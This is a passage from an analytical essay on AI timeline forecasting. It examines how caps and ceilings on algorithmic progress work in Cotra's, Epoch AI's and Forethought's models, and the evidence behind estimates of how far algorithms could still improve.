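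The cap therefore went from mattering a good deal at the median to mattering little because other inputs changed, not because anyone had learned more about the limits of algorithms. At the midpoint, default growth in spending on the largest training run rose from about 0.2 OOM a year to nearly 0.5. Epoch AI had also added the adjustment for the requirement being an upper bound. With faster spending and a lower requirement, most simulations meet the requirement before algorithmic progress reaches its cap.

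The cap matters a great deal in simulations that don't reach transformative AI early. Epoch AI also limits spending to a share of world output, with a median of about 0.14%, or roughly 165 billion dollars. Spending starts at 61 million dollars and, at the newer growth rate, reaches that median limit around 2030. A simulation that has not reached transformative AI by then loses its fastest source of growth. Algorithms typically reach their own cap within the following decade or so, after which growth comes mostly from cheaper and more specialised chips.

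The published probabilities rise from 57% in 2030 to 85% in 2050, then by only 6 percentage points over the next fifty years. Starting from the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of 2023, the median spending limit and the median algorithmic cap together allow about 10³⁴ effective FLOP before any improvement in chips. With the 10th-percentile cap the total is 10³¹, and with the 90th-percentile cap it is nearly 10⁴¹. Barnett's own distribution puts about a sixth of the probability above 10³⁵ FLOP, where the size of the cap can determine whether a simulation reaches the required compute in the 2040s, in the 2080s or not at all this century.

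Without any cap, the late tail would nearly disappear. Algorithms gaining 0.37 OOM a year would improve by 28 OOM by 2100, enough to meet a requirement of 10⁵³ FLOP with a training run no larger than those of 2023. In 9% of simulations, the compute requirement isn't met before 2100, largely because of the cap.

### What an internal poll can support

Epoch AI says only that the default interval for the cap came from an internal poll. It doesn't give the number of respondents, the question's wording or anyone's reasons. For the slowdown factor and the required length of text, Barnett and Besiroglu say they collected estimates from team members and took the arithmetic or geometric mean, whichever they thought more appropriate.

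If Epoch AI handled the cap the same way, the choice of mean could matter as much as the opinions. Suppose one colleague thinks algorithms can gain 3 OOM and another thinks 12. The arithmetic mean is 7.5 and the geometric mean is 6, a thirtyfold difference in the improvement factor. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If one person's interval is 2 to 4 OOM and another's is 8 to 16, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 10, which is entirely above the first person's interval.

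A poll of researchers who study algorithmic progress is usually more reliable than a single guess, because individual errors partly cancel. But colleagues at a small institute read the same papers and talk to each other, so they probably share some errors, and those don't cancel. A poll also can't make up for evidence its respondents lack. In 2023 they had measurements of how fast algorithms had improved on a few tasks, but nothing comparable on how far improvement could go.

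The baseline rate also began as an internal poll. Within a few months, Epoch AI replaced it with an interval based on the study of image classifiers, and the midpoint fell from 0.55 to 0.43 OOM a year. The staff's estimate had been reasonable but somewhat high, at least if computer vision is the right comparison. Epoch had no such study to replace the polled cap.

Outside forecasters could help with some of the inputs. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, did not find Epoch's forecasts particularly objectionable, though he had not had time to examine them carefully, and he thought commissioning forecasts for the model would be easy enough. That would work well for spending in 2030, because people can check the forecasts that year and learn which forecasters to trust. For the cap, later progress can show that a forecast was too low, but not that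 it was too high. If algorithms gain 3 OOM, everyone who said 2 is wrong. But if they then stall for ten years, a forecaster who said 8 can reasonably reply that progress may resume.

The poll is best read as an expression of ignorance with rough bounds, since its respondents evidently did not think they could narrow the cap to within a few OOM. The interval gives no reason to prefer a cap of 5 OOM to one of 3 or 8. It is also wide enough to include quite different views. For instance, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that about 12 OOM of software gains are possible, which is at the interval's upper edge.

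### A distribution instead of a number

*A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, the post that introduced the Direct Approach, criticises Cotra for using point estimates of algorithmic progress, which arguably makes her forecast too confident. Sampling the cap fixes this problem, and the effect can be large. Suppose physical compute will eventually close all but 8 OOM of the gap to the requirement. With a cap fixed at 5.2 OOM, the median of Epoch AI's distribution, transformative AI never arrives. When the cap is sampled from that distribution, transformative AI can arrive in the 26% of simulations where the cap is at least 8 OOM. If algorithms must supply only 3 OOM, transformative AI always arrives eventually under the fixed cap, but 20% of the sampled caps are too low.

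Cotra's caps of 2 to 5 OOM run from about the 7th to the 48th percentile of Epoch AI's distribution. They would fall slightly lower in the distribution if counted from 2022 instead of 2020. Epoch AI's staff were thus more open than she was to large improvements but did not treat her numbers as implausible.

Her caps also rise with the requirement, whereas Epoch AI samples the cap independently of the requirement. A simulation can therefore combine a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP with a cap of 12 OOM, which implies that someone could eventually train a transformative system with 10¹⁴ FLOP. A single Nvidia H100 can do that much arithmetic in a fortieth of a second, based on the chip speeds in the framework essay. Such absurd combinations have almost no effect on the forecast dates, since developers can afford 10²⁶ FLOP long before algorithms improve by 12 OOM.

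The opposite pairing, a high compute requirement with a low cap, does affect the results. If a simulation draws a requirement of 10³⁸ FLOP and a cap of 2.2 OOM, the requirement can never fall below about 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Such pairs are plausible if the requirement is high because the task is hard. If it is high mostly because today's methods use compute inefficiently, drawing the two values independently puts too many simulations in the late tail of the forecast.

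## Ceilings in models where research effort drives algorithmic progress

In Cotra's and Epoch AI's forecasts, algorithms improve at a rate that the forecaster chooses beforehand, until they reach the cap. That rate doesn't depend on the number of researchers, and it doesn't rise when AI systems begin to do research. Another family of models includes Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, Epoch AI's GATE and the AI Futures Model. These models use an equation from growth economics in which the rate depends on research effort and on how much researchers have already found.

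Progress in such models can slow because of diminishing returns or because of a ceiling. Under diminishing returns, each improvement takes more research than the last, but enough research always produces another one. A ceiling is a level that no amount of research can pass. Forethought's essay on physical limits makes the same distinction and notes that progress could slow long before it reaches any limit.

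### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which gives the reasoning behind the Full Takeoff Model, uses a semi-endogenous growth model. Its main parameter is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Davidson puts r at about 1.25 for software. Reaching efficiency S then takes research proportional to S^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r), or about 1.74, times as much research as the one before.

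A research field therefore has to keep growing just to keep algorithms improving at a steady pace. Davidson guesses that spending on software research has grown by about 20% a year, and that it would grow by about 25% once governments and large companies recognise what advanced AI is worth. At 25%, efficiency grows by 1.25 × 25%, or about 31% a year. (These are continuous growth rates, so efficiency doubles every 2.2 years.)

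The evidence for 1.25 is thin. For growth in research input, Davidson had estimates based on the number of people publishing machine learning papers, which grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. He suspected that the true growth was lower. For the resulting efficiency gains, he relied mainly on the study of image classifiers that Cotra also used. He describes his figures for research and investment as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

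Because r applies to cumulative research, extra spending also takes time to work. Davidson calculates that if annual spending on chip research suddenly started growing by 17% a year instead of 5%, chips would take more than ten years to reach their new rate of improvement. A model with a fixed halving time can't represent this delay.

If humans do all the research, diminishing returns can limit algorithmic progress nearly as much as a cap. With r at 1.25, a gain of 5 OOM, which is Cotra's largest cap, takes 10,000 times as much cumulative research. At 25% growth a year, that takes about 37 years. The next 5 OOM takes another factor of 10,000. A field that started with 10,000 researchers would need a trillion to sustain the same pace through 10 OOM, so human research would stall well before then even without a cap. A cap matters much more when AI systems do the research, because better software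 then enlarges the workforce that produces it.

### When software improves itself

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates that situation. The starting point is the full automation of AI research, which they define as replacing every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The model holds the stock of chips constant from then on, so that only software improves:

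dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software and R is the research input. L is the cognitive labour that goes into research, C is the compute available for experiments, and a, b, c and d are constants that fix the starting speed. The exponent α sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. β is above 0 because improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The last equation creates a feedback loop by making research labour proportional to the quality of the software.

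To see where r comes from, leave out the last equation for a moment. With C constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to L^(λα) × S^(−β). Suppose labour grows steadily at rate n and software at rate g. For g to stay constant, the rise in the first factor must cancel the fall in the second, so λα × n = β × g. Then

r = g / n = λα / β

The median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2.

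Forethought's r is close to the Full Takeoff Model's 1.25, but the two numbers measure different things. The Full Takeoff Model compares all spending on software research with training efficiency. Forethought's r counts only cognitive labour, with the chips held fixed, and measures software in equivalent workers. By that definition, software has doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

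Now restore the last equation. Each doubling of software doubles the labour. If r is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last one did, so the larger workforce finishes it sooner. If r is below 1, the workforce falls behind. Writing p for λα, the exact relation is

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

At the median values, p is 0.3 and each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before. Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months and that full automation makes progress 8 times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The doubling times form a decreasing geometric series, so infinitely many doublings fit into 11 months.

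Something must therefore stop the process if r is above 1. If r is below 1, software still has no maximum, but the model no longer produces absurd results. With r at 0.6 and the same p, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so after a ten-billionfold gain a doubling takes 100 times as long as it did at the start.

### A ceiling felt from a distance

Forethought adds a ceiling by making r fall. If the ceiling is N doublings away at the start, then after i doublings

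r = r₀ × (1 − i/N)

Each doubling lowers r by the same amount until r reaches zero at the ceiling, where more research produces no further improvement. Davidson had used a similar method for chips in the Full Takeoff Model. He estimated from recent graphics processors that each doubling of cumulative research gives 5.2 doublings of computing power per dollar, and he made that number fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

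The rule has a consequence that is easy to derive. Software progress accelerates only while r is above 1. Setting r₀ × (1 − i/N) equal to 1 and solving for i/N gives

fraction of the distance covered when acceleration ends = 1 − 1/r₀

At the median r₀ of 1.2, acceleration ends after 17% of the distance to the ceiling. At 3.6, the top of the range, it lasts for 72%. Forethought puts the ceiling 6 to 16 OOM beyond full automation, by adding up guesses about how inefficient human learning is. If the ceiling is 11 OOM away, the middle of that range, progress in the median case begins to slow after less than 2 OOM. By contrast, Epoch AI's formula reduces algorithmic progress by only 0.02 OOM when uncapped progress is one OOM short of the cap.

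Davidson and Houlden also ran the model with the ceiling 7, 10.5 and 14 years away, where a year means a year of AI progress at the recent pace, or about one OOM of effective compute. The more distant the ceiling, the longer software accelerated and the higher it levelled off. Their published pseudocode is short enough to work through by hand, which shows how large the differences are. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so one year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. With the median values for everything else:

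| Distance to the ceiling (years of AI progress) | Peak speed, relative to the speed just after full automation | Progress in the first 12 months, with r falling | Time to reach the ceiling if r stayed at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.2 times | 3.6 years | 9.4 months |
| 10.5 | 1.3 times | 4.3 years | 10.4 months |
| 14 | 1.4 times | 4.9 years | 10.8 months |

Doubling the distance to the ceiling from 7 to 14 years of progress adds only about a third to the first year's progress. How r falls matters far more. If r stayed at 1.2 until software hit the ceiling, the first year would bring the full 7, 10.5 or 14 years of progress, two to three times as much as under the published rule.

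Forethought concedes that the straight-line rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen a long way from the ceiling, for instance because the remaining improvements require enormous experiments that nobody can run, or they might hold up until the last OOM. Neither theory nor the history of algorithms specifically supports a straight-line decline, and Davidson and Houlden present it as a simple choice. The shape of the decline affects the results more than whether the ceiling is 7 or 14 OOM away, at least when r starts near 1.2.

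Because r falls, a given ceiling is also more restrictive than it would be in Cotra's model. With the ceiling at 10.5 years, software progress drops back to its recent, human-driven pace after a little over two years, when software has covered 56% of the distance to the ceiling. Progress keeps slowing after that, even though an enormous AI workforce is doing the research. Over any period of a few years, a nominal limit of 10.5 OOM acts more like a limit of about 6.

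The distance to the ceiling matters much more when r starts high. At r₀ = 3.6, with the other parameters at their medians, the peak speed is roughly 75 times the starting speed for a ceiling 7 years away, 650 times for 10.5 years and 5,500 times for 14 years. Software then covers more than 90% of the distance in about three months, so the first year's progress almost exactly equals the distance to the ceiling.

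Forethought finds a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and an 18% chance for at least ten. It also concludes that progress over a year won't be 30 times faster than now without a major change of paradigm. The simulations had to produce this last result because they place the ceiling at most 16 years of progress away, so no draw can fit 30 years of software gains into one. Davidson and Houlden say that would take 30 OOM. The conclusion is therefore only as good as the guess about the ceiling, which they describe as especially uncertain.

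### How the ceiling lowers r

The distance to the ceiling enters the model a second time, through the estimate of r. Forethought starts with Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, and adjusts that figure in five steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
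| Better training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines to devise new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches the ceiling | 1.2 |

Most of these steps rest on judgement. The first doubles r, a multiplier Davidson and Houlden chose because small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. The cut from 3 to 1.7 in the fifth row comes from comparing two halving times for image classifiers, nine months in Epoch AI's study and 16 months in the OpenAI study, which held the performance level fixed.

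The ceiling enters in the last step. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about 10 OOM from the limit and that r falls linearly to zero over that distance, by 0.17 per OOM. They expect about 3 OOM of progress by 2030, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2.

The adjusted value of r is 1.7 × (1 − 3/K), where K is the assumed distance to the limit in OOM. A K of 16 gives 1.4, a K of 6 gives 0.85, and r equals 1 when K is about 7.3. A nearby ceiling therefore limits total improvement and also removes the feedback that would have accelerated it. By this method, anyone who thinks algorithms are now 7 OOM from their limit should expect no acceleration after full automation, only an initial jump in speed followed by a slowdown.

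The adjustment is slightly inconsistent about the base year. It uses about 10 OOM as the distance today, but that is Forethought's estimate of the distance at full automation. A variant of the model that starts from today's AI puts the median distance at 14 OOM, 3 more than at full automation. Setting K to 14 raises r from 1.2 to 1.34, and acceleration then lasts for 25% of the remaining distance instead of 17%.

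The simulations also draw r and the distance to the ceiling from separate distributions, although the method for estimating r links the two. Low values of r should be paired with nearby ceilings more often than they are in the samples. The effect is probably modest. If 3 OOM of progress come before full automation, ceilings 6 and 16 OOM beyond it correspond to r values of about 1.1 and 1.4, a narrow band within the sampled range of 0.4 to 3.6.

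### Limits in the Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model

Forethought's model starts at full automation, so it can't predict when that will happen. The Full Takeoff Model covers the years before. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and the share of tasks that AI can perform rises as training runs grow. AI therefore speeds up research gradually, long before it can do all of the work. With Davidson's parameter ranges, the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work is 2045, and the median time from 20% automation to full automation is 3.6 years.

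The hardware limit in this model doesn't apply to algorithms. It reflects physical limits on how many operations a chip can perform per dollar or per joule, which don't determine how many operations a learner needs. The model uses the growth equation for software, with r at about 1.25, and that equation alone sets no upper bound on S. Any cap on software therefore has to be a separate assumption, with its own value and justification.

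The same is true of GATE, which keeps the semi-endogenous equation for software. A forecaster can't infer a cap from either model's law of motion or from an eventual slowdown in its simulated progress. Diminishing returns also slow progress once investment stops growing quickly.

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, bases its compute requirement on a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, rather than on the human brain. It divides AI research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. After full automation, progress accelerates if improvements in taste outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others the acceleration fades until developers acquire more chips.

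Its developers describe the last stage as levelling off at the limits of intelligence. This is an upper limit on how intelligent AI can become, whereas Cotra's caps set a minimum for the compute requirement.

The ceiling's effect also depends on where it lies relative to the forecast event. Forethought measures its 6 to 16 OOM from the moment of full automation, so a ceiling in that range determines how far AI progresses afterwards but can't delay full automation itself. In a model that forecasts when transformative AI arrives, the same ceiling wouldn't bind unless transformative AI needed many OOM more effective compute than automating AI research does.

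### The dispute over experiment compute

Some critics expect a shortage of compute for experiments, rather than a limit on the algorithms themselves, to end a software-only acceleration. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that the acceleration would last for no more than about one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing the chips that used to serve a thousand people may spend most of their time waiting for compute.

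The disagreement comes down to how well labour can substitute for experiments. Forethought's equation for R assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. Doubling the labour then always multiplies the research input by 2^α, however scarce experiments have become. With α at 0.5, 900 times as much labour gives 30 times the research input. With λ at 0.6, software progress becomes 30^0.6, or about 7.7, times as fast. (Davidson and Houlden get 15 from the same equation by assuming that faster thinking, unlike extra workers, causes no duplication.)

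Now suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1. The research input becomes

R = 2LC / (L + C)

which can never exceed 2C. With 900 times the labour and the same chips, R is just under 2, and progress is only 1.5 times as fast. Both formulas describe the same starting point, so present-day data on the importance of each input can't distinguish them. They come apart only when labour grows enormously and compute doesn't, which has never happened.

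Surveys of AI researchers are the most direct evidence on the question. In one, researchers thought they would make 40% slower progress with a tenth of the compute. AI 2027 used this result and some further assumptions to estimate that full automation would speed up software progress 21-fold. In another survey, five researchers estimated speed-ups of between 2-fold and 20-fold for AI progress as a whole, with a geometric mean of 5. These answers suggest that labour can substitute for compute fairly easily. But a tenfold cut in compute is a far milder change than having 900 times as much labour share the same machines, and five guesses about a laboratory unlike any the researchers have worked in are weak evidence.

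Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that fixed compute would slow progress but think researchers could work around it. Algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them. Forethought adds that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of compute. Developers have therefore never been able to do many more such experiments from one year to the next, yet algorithms have kept improving.

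That last argument is a good reply to the claim that progress needs ever more large experiments, but a weaker one to the claim that it needs ever larger experiments. Each new scale of hardware has let researchers look for methods that nobody could have tried before, and a fixed stock of chips would end that. Forethought cuts r from 4 to 3 for the lack of growth in experiments generally, then from 3 to 1.7 for the lack of growth in their scale. Without those two cuts, its median r would be well above 2.

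A related obstacle is that developers must retrain their models to benefit from new algorithms, and a training run can take months. Forethought modeled this by assuming that developers use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. The chance of making ten years of progress in one year barely changed, at 19% with retraining and 17% without.

The two sides are also closer than their headline figures suggest. Forethought predicts that the software explosion will probably last for at least several OOM, and contrasts this with Erdil and Barnett's single OOM. But at Forethought's median values, progress stops accelerating after 1.8 OOM. It then gradually slows, while staying faster than the recent pace for several more OOM. Someone could agree with Erdil and Barnett that the acceleration is short and still expect several years' worth of progress in one year, if the initial jump in speed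 is large enough.

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right, their figure is not a cap on algorithms. Take the case where labour is so plentiful that only compute limits research. R is then constant, and the law of motion becomes

dS/dt = constant × S^(1−β)

Software keeps improving without limit. With β at 0.25, each tenfold gain in software makes the next doubling take 1.8 times as long. If developers then install ten times as many chips, research effort (R) rises tenfold and progress becomes about four times as fast (10^0.6). Adding chips would not raise a true ceiling, because experiments can't find algorithms better than the best possible one.

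It would therefore be a mistake to enter Erdil and Barnett's figure as a cap of 1 OOM in a model like Cotra's. Her forecast has physical compute growing for decades, and part of that growth would go into experiments. A bottleneck in experiments makes growth in A(t) depend on C(t), so that the two slow down together when spending levels off, but it doesn't set a minimum for the compute requirement.

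## Estimates of how far algorithms could still improve

To set a minimum on the compute requirement, a forecaster needs a reason to think that no algorithm could succeed with less. Diminishing returns and a shortage of compute for experiments do not provide one. The human brain is the natural starting point because it already learns every job that people do, and researchers have rough estimates of how much computation that takes.

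### The computation in a human upbringing

Forethought estimates a person's lifetime learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years. The rate comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he compared four ways of estimating what a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, and consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded, in the summary that Open Philanthropy published, that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough.

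These estimates are very uncertain. One of the four methods, based on the brain's capacity to pass signals between its parts, gives very preliminary results of 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith also put the probability that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP per second below 10%. Over a billion seconds, those rates come to 10²³, 3 × 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP. This calculation assumes that the same rate covers both the brain's moment-to-moment performance and the slow changes by which it learns.

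Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP over 32 years. Epoch AI's visual guide gives a much higher figure for the lifetime count in her report, 10²⁷ FLOP, which probably includes an upward adjustment. The table below uses 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Anchor | Floor under Cotra's cap (FLOP) | Floor's distance above 10²⁴ | Cotra's cap | Cap that would lower the floor to 10²⁴ |
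|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁶ | 2 OOM | 2 OOM | 4 OOM |
| Short-horizon | 3 × 10²⁹ | 5.5 OOM | 2 OOM | 7.5 OOM |
| Genome | 3 × 10³⁰ | 6.5 OOM | 3 OOM | 9.5 OOM |
| Medium-horizon | 3 × 10³¹ | 7.5 OOM | 3 OOM | 10.5 OOM |
| Long-horizon | 10³⁴ | 10 OOM | 4 OOM | 14 OOM |
| Evolution | 10³⁶ | 12 OOM | 5 OOM | 17 OOM |

All six floors are higher than the total computation a brain does during a human upbringing. A higher estimate of the brain's computing speed would close some of these gaps, but not the biggest ones. At 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the brain's total exceeds the lifetime floor, but the other five floors are still at least 1,000 times higher than that total. Even at 10²¹ FLOP per second, the long-horizon floor is 10,000 times the brain's total and the evolution floor is a million times. Epoch AI's Direct Approach gives a floor closer to the brain's total. Its central requirement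 of 10³² FLOP and its median cap of 5.2 OOM imply a floor of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 600 times the brain's total under the original estimate.

Developers can copy software once they have trained it, so one upbringing can be a reasonable bar even though a single human expert wouldn't transform the world. Even training a separate expert from scratch for each of 1,000 occupations, at 10²⁴ FLOP each, would take 10²⁷ FLOP, which is below every floor in the table except the lifetime anchor's.

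The comparison can only show that a cap is too small. If AI developers can find a method as good as the brain's, the cap has to be at least as large as the figure in the last column. It could be much larger, since nobody has shown that the brain is the most efficient learner possible.

### What evolution had already done

The usual reply is that the 10²⁴ FLOP estimate for a human upbringing omits the hundreds of millions of years of natural selection that shaped a newborn's brain, including its wiring, drives and rules for learning. Cotra's evolution anchor puts that whole process at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

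The reply is right about biology, but it combines the compute used in the final training run with the research needed to find the method used in that run. Timeline models separate the two, and their compute requirement covers only the training run. Most of evolution's work was research in this sense, because it produced a design that every later human inherits without repeating that work. If researchers found an equally good design, their training run would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, however much effort the search had taken.

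An automated search is harder to classify. Suppose ideas and small experiments can't produce a brain-like design, and computers have to test vast numbers of designs over whole simulated lifetimes to find one. Developers would have to run that search before they had a transformative system, so its compute would count toward the requirement. The evolution anchor assumes roughly this. Its floor of 10³⁶ FLOP equals the compute of a trillion human upbringings, about ten times the number of people who have ever lived. Defending that floor requires believing that by 2100 researchers won't have found a search that needs less compute, even though evolution searched blindly and they can study what it found. Forethought illustrates this blindness with a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began.

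The brain also inherits little information. Forethought roughly estimates that the genome holds no more than about a billion bits. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome has at most about one bit for every 100,000 synapses. That is too little to encode an expert's knowledge, so the genome must mostly encode compact rules for growing and learning. This limits how much researchers would have to discover, but it doesn't make the discovery easy, because even a short piece of information, such as a lost encryption key, can be extremely hard to find.

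The brain is therefore strong evidence against Cotra's floors as limits on what algorithms could ever do. It is weaker evidence against them as forecasts of what researchers will have found by 2100. She probably meant them as forecasts, since her spreadsheet has an input for the maximum improvement by that year. But a cap of that kind should rise with the amount of research, so a modeller can't reuse one from a forecast in which people do the research in a model in which millions of AI systems do it.

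### Forethought's list of possible gains

The brain comparison only covers improvement up to human efficiency. Forethought tried to estimate how much further algorithms could improve, and the range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude in its simulation comes from that estimate.

Davidson and Houlden start their estimate with the first AI able to automate AI research. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by 2030. They also assume that, once trained, it does as much useful research per FLOP as an expert's brain. On these assumptions, it is 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) less efficient at learning than a person. They present this as a toy calculation and widen it to 2 to 6 OOM because both the training run and the brain's computation are uncertain.

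They then list seven ways in which a learner could do better than a human:

| Source of the gain | Factor | In OOM |
|---|---|---|
| More experience relative to the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant experience | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
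| Going further along the lines on which humans differ | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |

The first item is the largest and has the most mathematical support. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that, for a given amount of compute, language models perform best with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Forethought treats each synapse as a parameter and each second of life as a data point, which gives a person 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ data points, or 0.00001 data points per parameter. By the Chinchilla rule, a much smaller network with much more experience would perform as well with far less compute. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that it would need 4.5 orders of magnitude less.

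The result looks doubtful because it is hard to believe that the smaller network it implies would match a human expert. Taking 4.5 OOM off 10²⁴ FLOP leaves 3 × 10¹⁹. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so with 20 tokens per parameter the network would have about 500 million parameters and learn from 10 billion data points. That corresponds to a brain with 1/200,000 of our synapses that learns for about 300 years, or to a language model a third the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. People evidently get much more out of each data point than the Chinchilla formula implies, so the formula probably doesn't describe them, and the saving it predicts may not exist. Forethought acknowledges that the brain might scale in a completely different way, which is presumably why the range starts as low as 10.

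A machine learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning, and much of their education covers poetry, history and other subjects that don't help with AI research. An AI system could study relevant material around the clock, which gives an improvement of at least a factor of 3. Its material could also be better, since an outstanding teacher who prepares a lesson very carefully can help people learn much faster, and AI systems might eventually provide demonstrations of superhuman work.

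Brains operate under physical constraints. Signals travel slowly across a three-dimensional organ, and a brain can't reuse the same set of connections in several places. A synapse can change only in response to what happens near it, while training methods for neural networks adjust every parameter at once. But chips have constraints too, particularly in moving data to and from memory. Evolution could also adapt the brain's hardware and learning rules to each other, whereas chips would stay the same during a software explosion.

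For the differences between humans, Forethought starts from a rough calculation that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning is equivalent to about 30 IQ points. A 100-point gain would then equal a little over three doublings, or a factor of 10. Better learning algorithms could include ones too complicated to fit in a genome, or knowledge that AI systems write directly into a program. The coordination item is included because people have to work together through language, while copies of an AI system might pass each other their internal states.

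The low ends of the seven ranges add up to about 4 OOM and the high ends to about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high, saw some risk of counting the same gain twice, and lowered the high end to 10. Adding 4 to 10 OOM to the earlier 2 to 6 gives the total of 6 to 16 OOM.

Several items on the list seem to overlap. A learner whose material is all relevant and well presented needs less of it, so having more helps less. Whatever makes some people learn faster than others is presumably part of their learning algorithm, which is a separate item. And one way to improve the brain's algorithm would be to drop the rule that synapses respond only to their neighbours, which is already listed as a physical constraint.

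The correction for overlap lowers only the top of the range. If the items overlap, the low total is too high as well, but the bottom of the range stays at 4 OOM. Adding up the extremes also exaggerates the spread, because the total would reach them only if all seven factors came out low together or high together. If the factors were independent and each was uniformly distributed over its range on a log scale, the total would have an 80% chance of falling between about 7 and 11 OOM. That interval is probably too narrow, however, because the same small team collected all seven guesses, so the errors probably tend in the same direction.

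### How much of this is guesswork

In February 2025, six months before the seven-item list, Forethought's essay on physical limits put the remaining software gains at about 13 OOM, possibly more. It used the same method but started from GPT-6, then a future model, which it assumed would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 5 OOM more than a human upbringing. To this it added 4 to 12 OOM for gains beyond human learning, a range from Davidson's unfinished work, for a total of 9 to 17 OOM with a midpoint of 13.

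The midpoint of the later range, 6 to 16, is 11. Half of the drop from the February essay's figure comes from assuming a training run one-tenth the size, and half from lowering the top of the second step from 12 to 10. The February essay took that second step from an early version of the later work, so the two figures are versions of the same estimate, and their closeness doesn't make either more credible.

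In an online discussion of the later essay, a reader asked Forethought why fundamentally better learning algorithms should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 and not 300 or 3 million, and pointed out that the known physical limits on computation barely constrain the answer. Davidson agreed that this item was especially ungrounded. It covered all other possible improvements, and he had included it because a reviewer thought there might be more and leaving it out would have made the total too low. More generally, he had estimated the gains beyond human learning by interviewing people about what might be possible, asking them to guess the size of each gain, and having others review the results.

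Davidson accepted that he had probably understated the uncertainty and that the range should be much wider, with more weight on very large gains. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could improve the numbers substantially. The essay now says the estimate "involves a fair amount of guesswork".

He also defended the exercise by arguing that some of the items have a visible derivation, such as the hours people spend studying, and that his interviews could have turned up no large gains but turned up several. This is a good argument that algorithms could improve on human learning, but it supports the lower end of the range better than the upper end. A plausible mechanism is a reason to expect some gain, but no list of mechanisms can rule out the ones nobody has thought of. Forethought doubts the upper end mainly because machine learning has never produced efficiency gains nearly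 as large.

### Why these numbers don't fit Cotra's equation

Forethought's 6 to 16 OOM can't directly replace Cotra's 2 to 5 OOM. The base years differ, and, more importantly, Davidson and Houlden say that their figures limit how far capability can rise at a fixed training compute, while Cotra's equation needs a limit on how far compute can fall at a fixed capability.

The automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train. If 6 OOM were a downward limit, a later algorithm could train an equally good researcher with 10²² FLOP, about what a brain performs in four months. With 11 OOM it would need 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a brain performs in less than two minutes, and with 16 OOM it would need 10¹² FLOP, which a brain performs in a millisecond. Forethought makes the same point about the downward limit, noting that nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses in a single forward pass.

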